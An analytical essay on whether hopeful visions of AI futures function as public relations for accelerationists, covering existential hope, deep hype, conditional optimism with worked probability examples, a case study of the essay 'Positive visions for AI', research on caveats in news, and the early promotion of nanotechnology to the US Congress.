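# Hopeful visions of AI futures as advocacy, and their use by accelerationists

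## Existential hope, accelerationism and the charge of public relations

A hopeful vision of an AI future describes a society in which advanced artificial intelligence has turned out well, where diseases have cures, energy is cheap and people govern themselves better than they do now. Research institutes, charities and the heads of AI companies all publish such visions as essays, scenarios, stories and films. They usually say that people need a goal to work towards. Critics answer that the visions serve as public relations for the companies building AI and are hard to tell apart from the writing of people who want AI built as fast as possible.

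Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers have not settled on a definition. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) collects definitions ranging from systems that outperform people economically to conscious machines. The paper also cites some researchers who think language models already qualify and others who think current methods will never produce AGI.

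### From existential risk to existential hope

The phrase "existential hope" began as the counterpart of "existential risk", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Bloom, Pace and colleagues quote his definition in *Existential risk* as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) arrived at the second concept in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* while trying to repair a later version of that definition. They consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition misses exactly the sort of event people want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, a "permanent" loss turns out to have been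 temporary. Because potential comes in degrees, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has a 60 per cent chance of flourishing. The expected value is then 60. If a regime takes over and there is a 5 per cent chance of escape, which would restore the old prospects, the expected value falls to 0.05 × 60 = 3, so the takeover is a catastrophe. Losing the last chance of escape would be a second catastrophe, because the remaining 3 would go too. But if people do escape, the expected value jumps from 3 back to 60.

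Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an upward jump of this kind an existential eucatastrophe, after J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably one. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

This is a very austere notion of hope, a probability rather than a feeling. "Value" stands for whatever we care about, and the two authors describe no particular good future. Their practical lesson is that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, separately considers how useful the concept is in practice.

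Within three years, "existential hope" had taken on a warmer meaning. *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) collected comments from a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In it, the researcher Anders Sandberg described existential hope as the thought that "maybe the future is grander than we expect". Allison Duettmann had created existentialhope.com because she saw many projects that identified threats and very few that offered guidance on reaching something better. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has supported work on nanotechnology and other fields since 1986, now runs an initiative called Existential Hope. The initiative's *What if the future could actually be good?* defines the term as the belief that we can build a future in which humanity flourishes, and adds that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed".

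"Existential hope" first named a probability, then a belief, and then a programme with a podcast, fellowships and events. The charge of public relations makes no sense when applied to the 2015 definition, but it is at least fair to ask whether it applies to the programme, which sets out to change how people think about the future.

### What accelerationists want

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as they can, with little or no restraint. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write that accelerationists see AI as a transformative force waiting to be released, and regulation as premature and a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage. Accelerationists hope for a future of abundance, in which intelligence and energy feed each other's growth until scarcity ends. They expect entrepreneurs and engineers to bring this about,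 and see regulators and sceptics as obstacles. An online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) has argued for these views since 2022. The best-known accelerationist text is the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023.

### Three claims inside one charge

The charge that hopeful visions of AI are public relations combines three claims. The first is that the visions raise acceptance of AI whatever their authors intend, the second is that their authors say what accelerationists say, and the third is that the visions reflect the interests of whoever paid for them. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a novelist with no sponsor might write a book that softens opposition to AI, and a company might pay for a vision that changes nobody's mind.

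Critics often fail to distinguish between existential hope, accelerationism and public relations. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, resemble "hustles" or "pitches" more than attempts to think about the future. Its example is Altman's blog post "A Gentle Singularity", which had nearly 600,000 readers and which, according to the article, argues that AI is all upside. Altman plainly has something to sell, but a complaint about his tone can't show whether the post made those readers more willing to buy it.

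### Function: imaginaries and deep hype

Scholars in science and technology studies have developed the function claim into a concept, the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff's definition, quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev, begins: "Collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These futures are forms of social life that people expect advances in science and technology to make attainable. The first version of the concept, from 2009, dealt with national projects and ideas of nationhood. In *Shaping the future*, Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne treat Jasanoff's 2015 reformulation as the milestone.

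According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, imagined futures help justify new investment in science and technology, and the resulting advances help governments look like responsible stewards of the public good. The programme's phrase for this role is "instruments of legitimation". A vision can help legitimate a budget without anyone intending it to, and a sincere vision can do so as well as a cynical one, perhaps better.

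Critics sometimes forget that a vision must be shared to count as a sociotechnical imaginary. According to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, foundations and technology companies can have imaginaries, but one person's vision does not count until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. A critic who wants to use the concept against an essay or a scenario therefore needs evidence that this has happened.

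Such evidence exists for governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and treated the uncertainty about its future as a reason for leadership and intervention. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a lock-in, in which a state that has invested in AI needs returns and has to deliver what it promised. This is good evidence that official visions steer policy, but little evidence that a think tank's short stories do.

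Belsunces Gonçalves applies this idea to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Expectations rise around a product or breakthrough, investors hurry in before the opportunity closes, and disappointment often follows. What he calls deep hype lasts because it promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined date, so hardly anyone can check its promises now. He lists nine uncertainties that keep it going. Four are about AGI itself: what the term means, what AGI would be for, when it will come, and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

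Examples about timing and value strengthen the argument. In September 2024, Altman wrote of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft tied the achievement of AGI to at least $100 billion in profits, a financial test where one would expect a technical one.

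What he calls sociotechnical fictions fill these gaps. These are imagined things that people mistake for near-facts because they appear in technical papers, white papers and company announcements. They make AGI easy to picture and to want. Venture capital, which bets on technologies that don't exist yet, pays for the attempt to build it, and the size of the bets then makes the fiction seem more credible. His main example is OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, which was for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

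The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and built on statements by industry figures. Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure whether those statements changed what any investor, voter or legislator did. He also relies on the premise that AGI is not technically feasible, which is disputed. And some of the promises have dates by which they can be checked, such as Hassabis's 2030.

The charge of public relations applies to fearful stories as well as hopeful ones. Belsunces Gonçalves calls tales of extinction "wishful worries", a phrase he takes from David Brock. He argues that they draw attention away from present problems and let the heads of AI companies pose as guardians of the future. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and inflates it, to the coverage of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open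 letter, which called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, likewise treats utopian and dystopian endpoints as parts of one hype, which he describes as a tool for recruiting investors and limiting regulation. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides anecdotal support by mentioning Altman's claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, got him interested in the subject.

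The charge is partly right but goes too far. Hopeful and fearful writers both assume that AI will be enormously powerful, and a reader of either may come to believe it. But people can believe this without accepting AI's development, and someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has every reason to want it stopped. If a petition to halt training and a manifesto against all restraint both count as promotion, it is hard to say what anyone could write about powerful AI that would count as evidence against the charge. The narrower claim that both kinds of story can inflate people's expectations of AI is worth keeping, but only evidence about audiences can show which way those expectations shift their politics.

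Some critics of the industry don't think hype is the right target. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that AI is a series of political projects, and that hardly any of the problems would be solved if all the hype vanished.

### "What to aim for instead"

The advocates' basic reply is that people who hear only about disasters have nothing to aim for. The announcement of an *Existential Hope Day satellite to EAG Bay Area February 27*, an event held alongside an effective altruism conference, says that much attention goes to threats and little to "what to aim for instead".

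Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, makes the case for hopeful visions with an everyday example, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) carried. When a student asks him for career advice, he asks where she sees herself in the future. If she answered that she might be in a cancer ward or in jail, he would tell her that this is a terrible way to plan. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he said that people cooperate when they envision a positive outcome and that a focus on risk fragments society. He also admitted to misgivings about every scenario he wrote, however positive he tried to make it sound.

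The reply carries more weight when it comes from people with no stake in the industry's success. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, opens with a list of harms that includes deepfakes, exploited data labellers, more precise warfare and control by a few companies. They write that they spend most of their time arguing for reform of how AI is built. They fear that the people best placed to influence the technology will treat it as a lost cause and withdraw, and they cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. Their positive vision includes work to reform the industry, document and resist harmful uses, use AI to benefit communities, and renovate institutions.

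This is a good answer to anyone who thinks describing a good future is suspect in itself, but a much weaker answer to the function claim. It also helps the critics in one respect. Advocates write visions because they believe visions move people. If they are right, a vision can also move people to accept whatever they are offered, and its author cannot control which effect it has. Tegmark's point about cooperation and fragmentation is also an empirical claim, and in the interview he offers little support for it beyond a complaint about Hollywood.

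### Overlap, and what would count as co-optation

Critics who claim an overlap point to shared ideas and imagery. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, calls the quarrel between the "abundance crowd" and the "doomsters" a sectarian disagreement inside one movement, which is optimistic about how big the changes will be and how soon they will come. Belsunces Gonçalves places AGI's promoters in a single programme that is part cyberlibertarian (hostile to democratic regulation of technology) and part longtermist (concerned above all with the far future). Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and treat a whole family of such ideologies as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL.

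Some of these hopeful visions closely resemble accelerationist ones. In comments that Conn collected in 2018, Tegmark describes a universe that seems to him mostly dead, a wasted opportunity, and hopes to help life spread through it. Hassabis, in an interview that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, expects people to "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, says in the same collection of comments that we can use technology to solve any problem, in the sense that technology extends our ability to reach our goals. Five years later, Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve every material problem. Without the names, a reader might struggle to tell which of these two men belonged to the institute that would call for a pause. The same mixture appeared on existentialhope.com, where Moore (2018) found both a list of organisations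 working against existential risks and a page on life extension and whole brain emulation.

There is less overlap on what anyone should do. On the same 2018 page, Tegmark complains that people have put all their effort into making technology powerful and have neglected steering it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifesto-like texts: a warning of extinction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They asked what future each text contains, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can still decide. MIRI wants an international halt or strict limits, with an "off switch", while Andreessen treats regulatory overreach as the enemy, so it is difficult to call these one programme. But because MIRI's text is a warning,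 the study did not test a hopeful text by people who also fear the risks, where one would expect the overlap to be greatest. VICE's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence Is Not Real* explains this overlap by saying that those most worried about superintelligence also think a friendly one could be incredibly good for the world.

Two writers may share imagery because they read the same science fiction, because they agree, or because one co-opted the other's vision. To establish co-optation, a critic has to show that one writer borrowed the vision, dropped the conditions attached to it, and used it for ends the other rejects.

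Suppose an institute describes a future of cheap medicine that depends on independent inspectors licensing the largest AI systems. If a lobbyist quotes the passage about medicine, leaves out the inspectors, and argues against licensing, the lobbyist has co-opted the institute's work. If the lobbyist never saw that work and got the idea from a novel, the similarity is a coincidence. If the institute never named any conditions, the lobbyist left nothing out, and the fault is the institute's. If the institute also opposes licensing, the two are allies. Whether a case counts as co-optation therefore depends largely on whether the original optimism was conditional, a distinction that the economist Paul Romer and the philosopher John Danaher have each worked on.

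The claim that hopeful visions function as public relations for AI is easy to confuse with the claim that accelerationists co-opt them. A vision can make its readers more accepting of AI even if nobody co-opts it.

### Funding

Belsunces Gonçalves makes the funding claim about AGI as a whole. He argues that start-up investors need stories about technologies that have not yet earned anything, and that they encourage founders to overpromise. Altman spent more than half his career in venture capital. Rehak (2025) suggests more cautiously in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that talk of AGI persists partly because of business motives and partly because of science fiction.

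Knowing who funded a group doesn't show how the money affected its work. Belsunces Gonçalves names Elon Musk both as a generous funder of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, and as an early investor in OpenAI, whose model set the letter's threshold. Critics have funders as well. According to the UMBAU essay, technology companies often sponsor critical AI research, as Microsoft did with the AI Now Institute. In 2024, when Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI, AI Now called AGI "purely a marketing term", though Microsoft may have stopped funding the institute by then.

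A useful version of the claim has to say where the influence came in. A funder can shape a vision at four points:

- Choosing whom to pay. A foundation that supports only people who already expect AI to go well never has to ask anyone to be optimistic.
- Setting the brief. The rules of a contest may require a future in which AGI exists and life is good, and then nobody can enter a story in which people decided against building it.
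- Judging the results. Jurors reward some entries and pass over others, and next year's entrants read the winners.
- Deciding what is published. A sponsor may hold a veto over the final text, or may put its publicity budget behind the cheerful half of a report.

Contest rules and lists of jurors are usually public, and contracts usually aren't. The choice of whom to pay is the hardest form of influence to detect from the work itself, because every author can write exactly what they think while the collection as a whole still favors the funder's views. A reader would need to know who applied and was not funded.

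## What makes an optimistic claim about AI conditional

Someone who says that AI will cure most diseases may mean that it will do so whatever anyone does, or if governments and companies first get certain things right. Romer's *Conditional Optimism* illustrates the difference with two children. The complacent optimist is like a child waiting for presents, while the conditional optimist is like a child who wants to build a treehouse and thinks that, with wood, nails and some help from friends, they could end up with "something really cool".

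### Why progress only seems free

Romer, an economist who works on growth, first drew the contrast in 2016, after discussing a paper on natural resources by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff. Over two centuries, annual resource extraction grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, yet prices did not trend upward. Romer attributes this to technological progress, which the theory of endogenous growth treats as the result of things people do. Progress takes effort and resources, but it can seem to take none because the benefits of invention have been so large by comparison.

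At the meeting, someone asked how this optimistic analysis fits with climate change. Romer accepts the concern and argues that the same mechanism can do harm. Emitting greenhouse gases is free in the market, so fossil fuel is too cheap, and inventions that make it cheaper to extract make things worse. He proposes an emissions tax that starts very low and rises on a schedule everyone knows in advance. Inventors would then look for ways to give people what they want without emissions, instead of cheaper ways to extract fuel. People wouldn't mind the tax eventually becoming very high, because by then nobody would be paying it.

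Romer's optimism is explicitly conditional. If policies guide innovation towards beneficial discoveries and away from harmful ones, then people can end extreme poverty, raise living standards and stop doing new harm to nature. Without such policies, his theory predicts plenty of harmful innovation. Applied to AI, this means that an industry's brilliance is not enough to justify optimism. If companies profit from a system while other people are harmed by its accidents, the industry will use its ingenuity to build more such systems.

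Romer also claims that pessimism fosters denial, procrastination and apathy, while conditional optimism "brings out the best in us". His only evidence is the example of the Club of Rome, which he thinks was mistaken in its 1970s warnings about running out of fossil fuel and too eager to create urgency. His economic argument doesn't depend on this psychological claim. He is also fairly unworried about part of his own condition. He expects that getting the United States to act will be difficult, but bets that other countries will then follow more easily than most people think.

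The philosopher John Danaher reaches a similar position by asking when optimism about technology as a whole is reasonable. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. This definition is demanding, since technology could greatly improve the world and still leave more bad in it than good. Danaher finds strong forms of the view hard to justify, partly because nobody can foresee well how technologies will develop. He defends a modest form based on human agency, in which optimists have to work for the good outcome.

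### The arithmetic of an "if"

Let G stand for a good outcome and C for the conditions that an optimist names, such as independent inspection of the largest AI systems. The probability of a good outcome is then:

P(G) = P(G|C) × P(C) + P(G|not C) × P(not C)

Here P(G|C) is the probability of a good outcome if the conditions hold, and P(G|not C) is its probability if they don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conditional optimist puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9 if the conditions hold and 0.2 if they fail, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they will hold. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so this person thinks things will probably go badly, even though most listeners would call them an optimist.

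A booster would put both conditional probabilities near 0.9. The table gives invented numbers for both of them and for an optimist who agrees the conditions are essential but is sure the authorities will meet them.

| Speaker | Chance of a good outcome if the conditions hold | Chance if they fail | Chance that they hold | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional optimist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
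| Booster | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Optimist who trusts the authorities | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Guaranteeing the conditions would raise the conditional optimist's overall figure from 0.41 to 0.9, but the booster's by just over one percentage point. The booster therefore has almost no reason to spend money or time on inspectors.

The booster and the optimist who trusts the authorities sound alike in conversation because their overall confidence is nearly the same, but they would respond differently to bad news. If all the inspectors resigned, the confidence of the optimist who trusts the authorities would drop to 0.2, while the booster's would stay at 0.88. So high confidence alone doesn't show that somebody is a booster.

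The formula records what people believe and does not prove that the conditions cause the good outcome. Perhaps the countries that inspect AI systems would have managed well without inspectors because their governments are competent. Introducing inspectors elsewhere would then help less than the gap between 0.9 and 0.2 suggests.

Suppose the conditional optimist publishes only the 0.9, writing "If we get the safeguards right, AI will very probably give us a wonderful century." The claim is conditional in form and the optimist sincerely believes it, but it misleads because it leaves out the 0.3 and the 0.2. A reader who remembers only "very probably" will have an estimate more than double the optimist's own. Authors rarely print numbers like these, but an essay can mislead in the same way by spending twenty pages on the cures and half a sentence on the "if".

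Long lists of conditions make this worse, as the Effective Altruism Forum survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* inadvertently illustrates. One family of visions in the survey is liberal pluralism, in which no person, group or AI may impose its idea of a good life on others and anyone can leave a community they dislike. The survey gives five assumptions behind it:

- Freedom from domination is a core value that should bind even very capable agents.
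- People can really leave, even when some AI systems are vastly more capable than they are.
- Everyone can agree on the basic framework while disagreeing about almost everything else.
- There is enough space and wealth for many ways of life.
- Competition does not slowly make every community the same.

Each of the five sounds reasonable enough, but if each had a 0.8 chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

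A condition can also be empty. If C is "humanity manages AI wisely" and G is "AI turns out well", then P(G|C) is close to 1 because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and we learn nothing from the claim. A useful condition can be checked before the outcome is known, as someone could check whether a country had passed Romer's tax.

### Four questions to put to a vision

The arithmetic is a reason to check whether a hopeful essay, scenario or film names its conditions. If it doesn't, nobody can estimate P(C) or notice when it falls. Naming the conditions also makes co-optation easier to spot.

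Optimistic claims also differ in how clearly they say who must meet their conditions. Under Romer's plan, governments would pass a tax that gives inventors a reason to respond, and he names the country that should go first. Many writers on AI say only that "we" must be careful. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe the future they hope for but skip the dangerous period in which AI capabilities are advancing, the institutions for cooperation are incomplete and it is unsettled who will hold power. Its example is a future where abundance makes cooperation worthwhile, with little explanation of what would prevent a last scramble for position before the abundance arrived.

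A conditional vision should allow that development may have to slow or stop. This follows from a low value of P(G|not C). Someone who believes in a 0.2 chance without the conditions and a 0.9 chance with them has a strong reason to wait, provided that waiting makes the conditions more likely. The vision need only permit delay, because waiting also does harm when people die of diseases that a faster industry might have cured, and a careful author may decide against it. An author who rules out delay in every circumstance must think either that the conditions matter little or that delay could never help to meet them, and ought to say which. A slowdown can also be limited to some kinds of development. Romer wants innovation in general to continue while investment in fossil fuel extraction stops.

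Finally, an optimistic vision should describe some event or measurement that would lead its author to admit that things had gone wrong, though it need not predict the year cancer ends. Deep hype lasts because hardly anyone can check its promises. Romer's tax offers a rough test. If people were still paying large sums in tax on their emissions decades later, his plan would not have worked as he hoped.

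A short story can be good even if it fails all four questions. The questions matter for works that people use to argue about policy, which may include the Foresight Institute's scenarios and the essays by Vitalik Buterin and Dario Amodei.

### "Positive visions for AI"

Several writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who worry about AI catastrophe often publish, have called for more hopeful visions. Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, worries most about superintelligent AI arriving within a decade, but still thinks an end goal is essential for steering. *Mapping Positive Visions* argues that people can start from a desirable outcome and reason back to the decisions and institutions that might lead to it, whereas the range of futures that merely avoid catastrophe is too vast to guide anyone. On the related forum LessWrong, *Summary of our workshop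 on post-AGI outcomes* complains that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there". The best plan its author knows of is to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

Rudolf and Florence tried to supply a vision in their July 2024 essay *Positive visions for AI*. The essay is a fair test case because they want to keep the ambition of effective accelerationism and reject the rest. They agree with the movement that growth, innovation and energy matter enormously and that almost nobody gives them enough weight. But they say it treats the usefulness of innovation as a law of nature and so is incurious about exceptions. They also object that it worships the "thermodynamic will of the universe" instead of caring about human well-being.

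Rudolf and Florence's own vision begins with AI that files taxes and returns parcels, and household robots that wash the dishes. It then moves to easier coordination. One AI could search every job advert on a person's behalf and negotiate with an employer's AI, and two countries in dispute could simulate a war, see who would win, and settle without fighting. Everyone could have an expert adviser and a private tutor. Later, AI could speed up science and help to cure every disease, while a universal basic income would free people to paint, compete in games and see their friends. As part of their argument, Rudolf and Florence report that life satisfaction across countries has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head and 0.74 with the logarithm of energy use per head. These correlations can't show that AI-driven growth would make people happier, especially if the wealth went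 to a few owners.

The essay names its conditions fairly well. Rudolf and Florence expect another leap in human welfare "if we can safely control our AI systems and engineer good incentives" for the society that results. They think progress can continue for a long time if the loop from wealth to energy to AI to ideas doesn't become detached from the human economy. People could trust AI advisers more than scheming human ones if researchers succeed in aligning AI, which means making it reliably try to do what people want. These are real conditions, although "good incentives" is close to an empty one. They are also scattered through the middles of paragraphs. The advice that "boosting energy and wealth is good, actually" appears in the paragraph before the main "if", so an accelerationist could quote it verbatim without the condition.

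The essay says much less about who must meet the conditions. It mentions unsolved technical problems without saying which laboratories should solve them, or what a government should require before a company releases a system. Rudolf and Florence observe that industrialisation happened to make national power depend on an educated and prosperous middle class, and that advanced AI might break this link. This matters because the people who could share the wealth might then lose their reason to do so. They do not propose an institution that would respond to this worry.

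It is unclear whether they would accept a pause. They urge great caution in using AI systems to improve themselves, and they compare good policy to running a nuclear power station, where operators must keep the reaction from dying out or exploding. That comparison presumably allows for a shutdown, but they never say so, and they also write that we should reach, as fast as possible, the limit of what medicine can cure. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both quote the essay.

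The essay is better at describing failure. It takes human extinction seriously and also describes bad futures that fall short of it. In one, people replace friends and partners with AI companions and stop having children. In another, governments with the most computing power flood every conversation with persuasive defences of the status quo, so that no human idea can spread. These futures are specific enough to recognise. However, the essay sets no threshold, such as a rate of loneliness or a failed safety test, for concluding that its hopeful vision is becoming unlikely.

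Overall, *Positive visions for AI* is conditionally optimistic, but its conditions would be easy to leave out. Rudolf and Florence clearly think a good outcome is much less likely if those conditions aren't met, which separates them from boosters. They give readers little help in estimating how likely the conditions are to be met, and they say that their piece concentrates on the upside.

### Do readers remember the conditions?

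A critic could accept all this and still answer that conditions work like the small print in an advertisement, letting the author feel honest while the audience remembers the cures and forgets the "if". Psychologists know a version of this problem as the sleeper effect, which *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes in relation to fake news warnings. Someone reads a persuasive message and then a credible reason to doubt it. Over time, they stop connecting the two in memory, and the message becomes persuasive again. Readers of a hopeful essay might likewise remember the promise for longer than its conditions.

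No study cited here tested hopeful essays about AI. The closest evidence comes from health news, where writers face a similar choice between a striking claim and a qualified one. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments. In the first, 164 people read short news stories that either had no caveat, ended by mentioning the need for more research, or also explained why it was needed. Across the first three experiments, readers judged the researchers more cautious when a story had a caveat and found the story just as interesting. In the fourth, journalism students in a mock newsroom were no less willing to publish press releases that contained caveats.

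So readers do notice conditions, at least at first. But the participants in the first experiment answered immediately after reading, and the objection is about what they would believe months later. Bott and colleagues themselves review reasons to worry, including a well-known kind of experiment in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire and then that the closet was empty. Many still mention the cylinders when asked about the cause.

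Some warnings do last long enough to matter. People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* finds that labels marking a statement as false reversed the effect on average, so that people believed repeated statements less than new ones. This only partly answers the objection, because a condition marks a promise as something that may come true rather than as false, and that is a subtler thing to remember.

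Conditions can also disappear before a claim reaches its audience. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices and traced them to 2,257 news items. They suggested two kinds of change to some of the releases. One matched the main claims to the evidence, so that a release about a correlation would say that wine "may" raise the risk of cancer. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many releases in the comparison group were already cautious, so the differences between the randomised groups were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the first change was suggested and 52 per cent when it was not. Caveats appeared in 15 per cent of cases when the second was suggested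 and 10 per cent when it was not, a difference that could have been chance.

The differences were larger when Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they contained. If a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20 per cent of the news stories carried one. If it didn't, none of them did. This comparison was not randomised, so the press offices that accepted caveats may have differed from the rest in other ways. The loss of the caveat in four stories out of five supports the critic. But no journalist restored a caveat that the press office had left out, so an author who omits the conditions can hardly expect those who report the claim to supply them.

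Fear of losing the audience is a poor reason to leave out caveats. The trial found no evidence that caution reduced a press release's news coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found the same in an earlier collection of releases. Only about 15 per cent of those releases had caveats. Among the releases that made causal claims from correlational research, 63 per cent of those with caveats reached the news, compared with 47 per cent of those without.

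The best reply to the critic is to make the condition part of the promise. A disclaimer at the end of a story about cheap medicine is easy to cut. But if the story is about an inspector who prevents a disaster by refusing a licence and making a company redo its tests, nobody can retell it without the inspector. The trial gives this idea modest support. When a press release matched its main claim to the evidence, 67 per cent of news stories did so too, against 39 per cent when it didn't. News stories seem to keep cautious wording reasonably well when it is part of the claim, although this comparison too was not randomised.

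Karpf, in *A reply to Noah Smith*, raises a different difficulty, which better writing can't remove. He regards techno-optimism of Andreessen's kind as a political project to shield investors and entrepreneurs from democratic accountability. He thinks people should oppose it whether or not they believe that technology can improve the world with the right policies, because he judges optimism by which side it helps. But he also says that an optimist who wanted meaningful penalties for companies that do harm would be at odds with that project. Some conditions, then, place an author on one side of the political argument. Andreessen's allies could endorse "We must be careful", since it commits nobody to anything, but not a vision that requires regulators to be able to halt a training run.

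<!-- Note to the editor: the researcher's note on the Danaher manuscript (S2) says that the tool refused this paper, said not to look for it under another address, and that the page needs a check before use. I saw no sign that anyone had made that check, so I did not use the manuscript. The short paragraph on Danaher rests on the open-access discussion note among the background pages. His dimensions, four premises, five critiques and the detail of his agency-based version are therefore missing. If you clear the manuscript, they belong after that paragraph. -->

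## Nanotechnology visions and the US National Nanotechnology Initiative

The Foresight Institute, which now runs the Existential Hope programme, began with hopes for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler (1986), then affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described machines far too small to see that would build things out of molecules. He called them assemblers and claimed that they would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. The book made "nanotechnology" a familiar word. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a molecule.

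Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything, precisely and without pollution. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that he also expected them to bring near-immortality and let people colonise the solar system. Drexler's book has a chapter called "Engines of Abundance", but another, "Engines of Destruction", warns that thinking machines and self-copying assemblers threaten people and life on Earth. The best-known version of this danger is "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that keep copying themselves until they destroy whole ecosystems.

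Drexler's optimism was conditional. According to Foresight International's review of his book *Engines of Creation*, he thought competition would drive development forward whatever anyone wished, so people had to get better at foreseeing dangers and steering away from them. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, which is separate from Foresight International, in the year the book came out. The institute says its purpose was to secure the benefits while avoiding misuse and unintended consequences.

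But he saw almost no case for delay. In 2003 he wrote that, in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing, his later name for building things this way, would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Using his book to argue for more research would therefore not have gone against his wishes.

### How the promise reached Congress

In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian McCray (2005) traces how advocates promoted nanotechnology to the US government. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler testified that controlling matter molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. Gore was enthusiastic, and already knew the 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined engineering at this scale.

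Many scientists were scornful. The chemist David Jones, reviewing a popular book on the subject, said that nanotechnology would remain an exhibit in the "freak-show" of boundless technical optimism until someone answered the scientific questions. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), wanted a programme without the exaggerated claims. In 1997 he helped organise a workshop that produced a sober survey of research around the world. The federal government was then spending $115 million a year on the field.

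Roco's kind of nanotechnology was much broader than Drexler's. The official definition covers research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across that have new properties because of their size, including the coatings on stain-resistant trousers. Keiper (2003) wrote in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that the word had a "strange dual meaning". Because of this ambiguity, a politician could interpret a scientist's request for money to study coatings as a request to remake the world.

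The language became grander as the plan came closer to needing money. In April 1998 Neal Lane, a physicist who served as President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray considers "straight from Drexler's writings". In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, told the House science committee that a golden era was about to begin. He spoke of his own cancer and the medical breakthroughs the research might bring.

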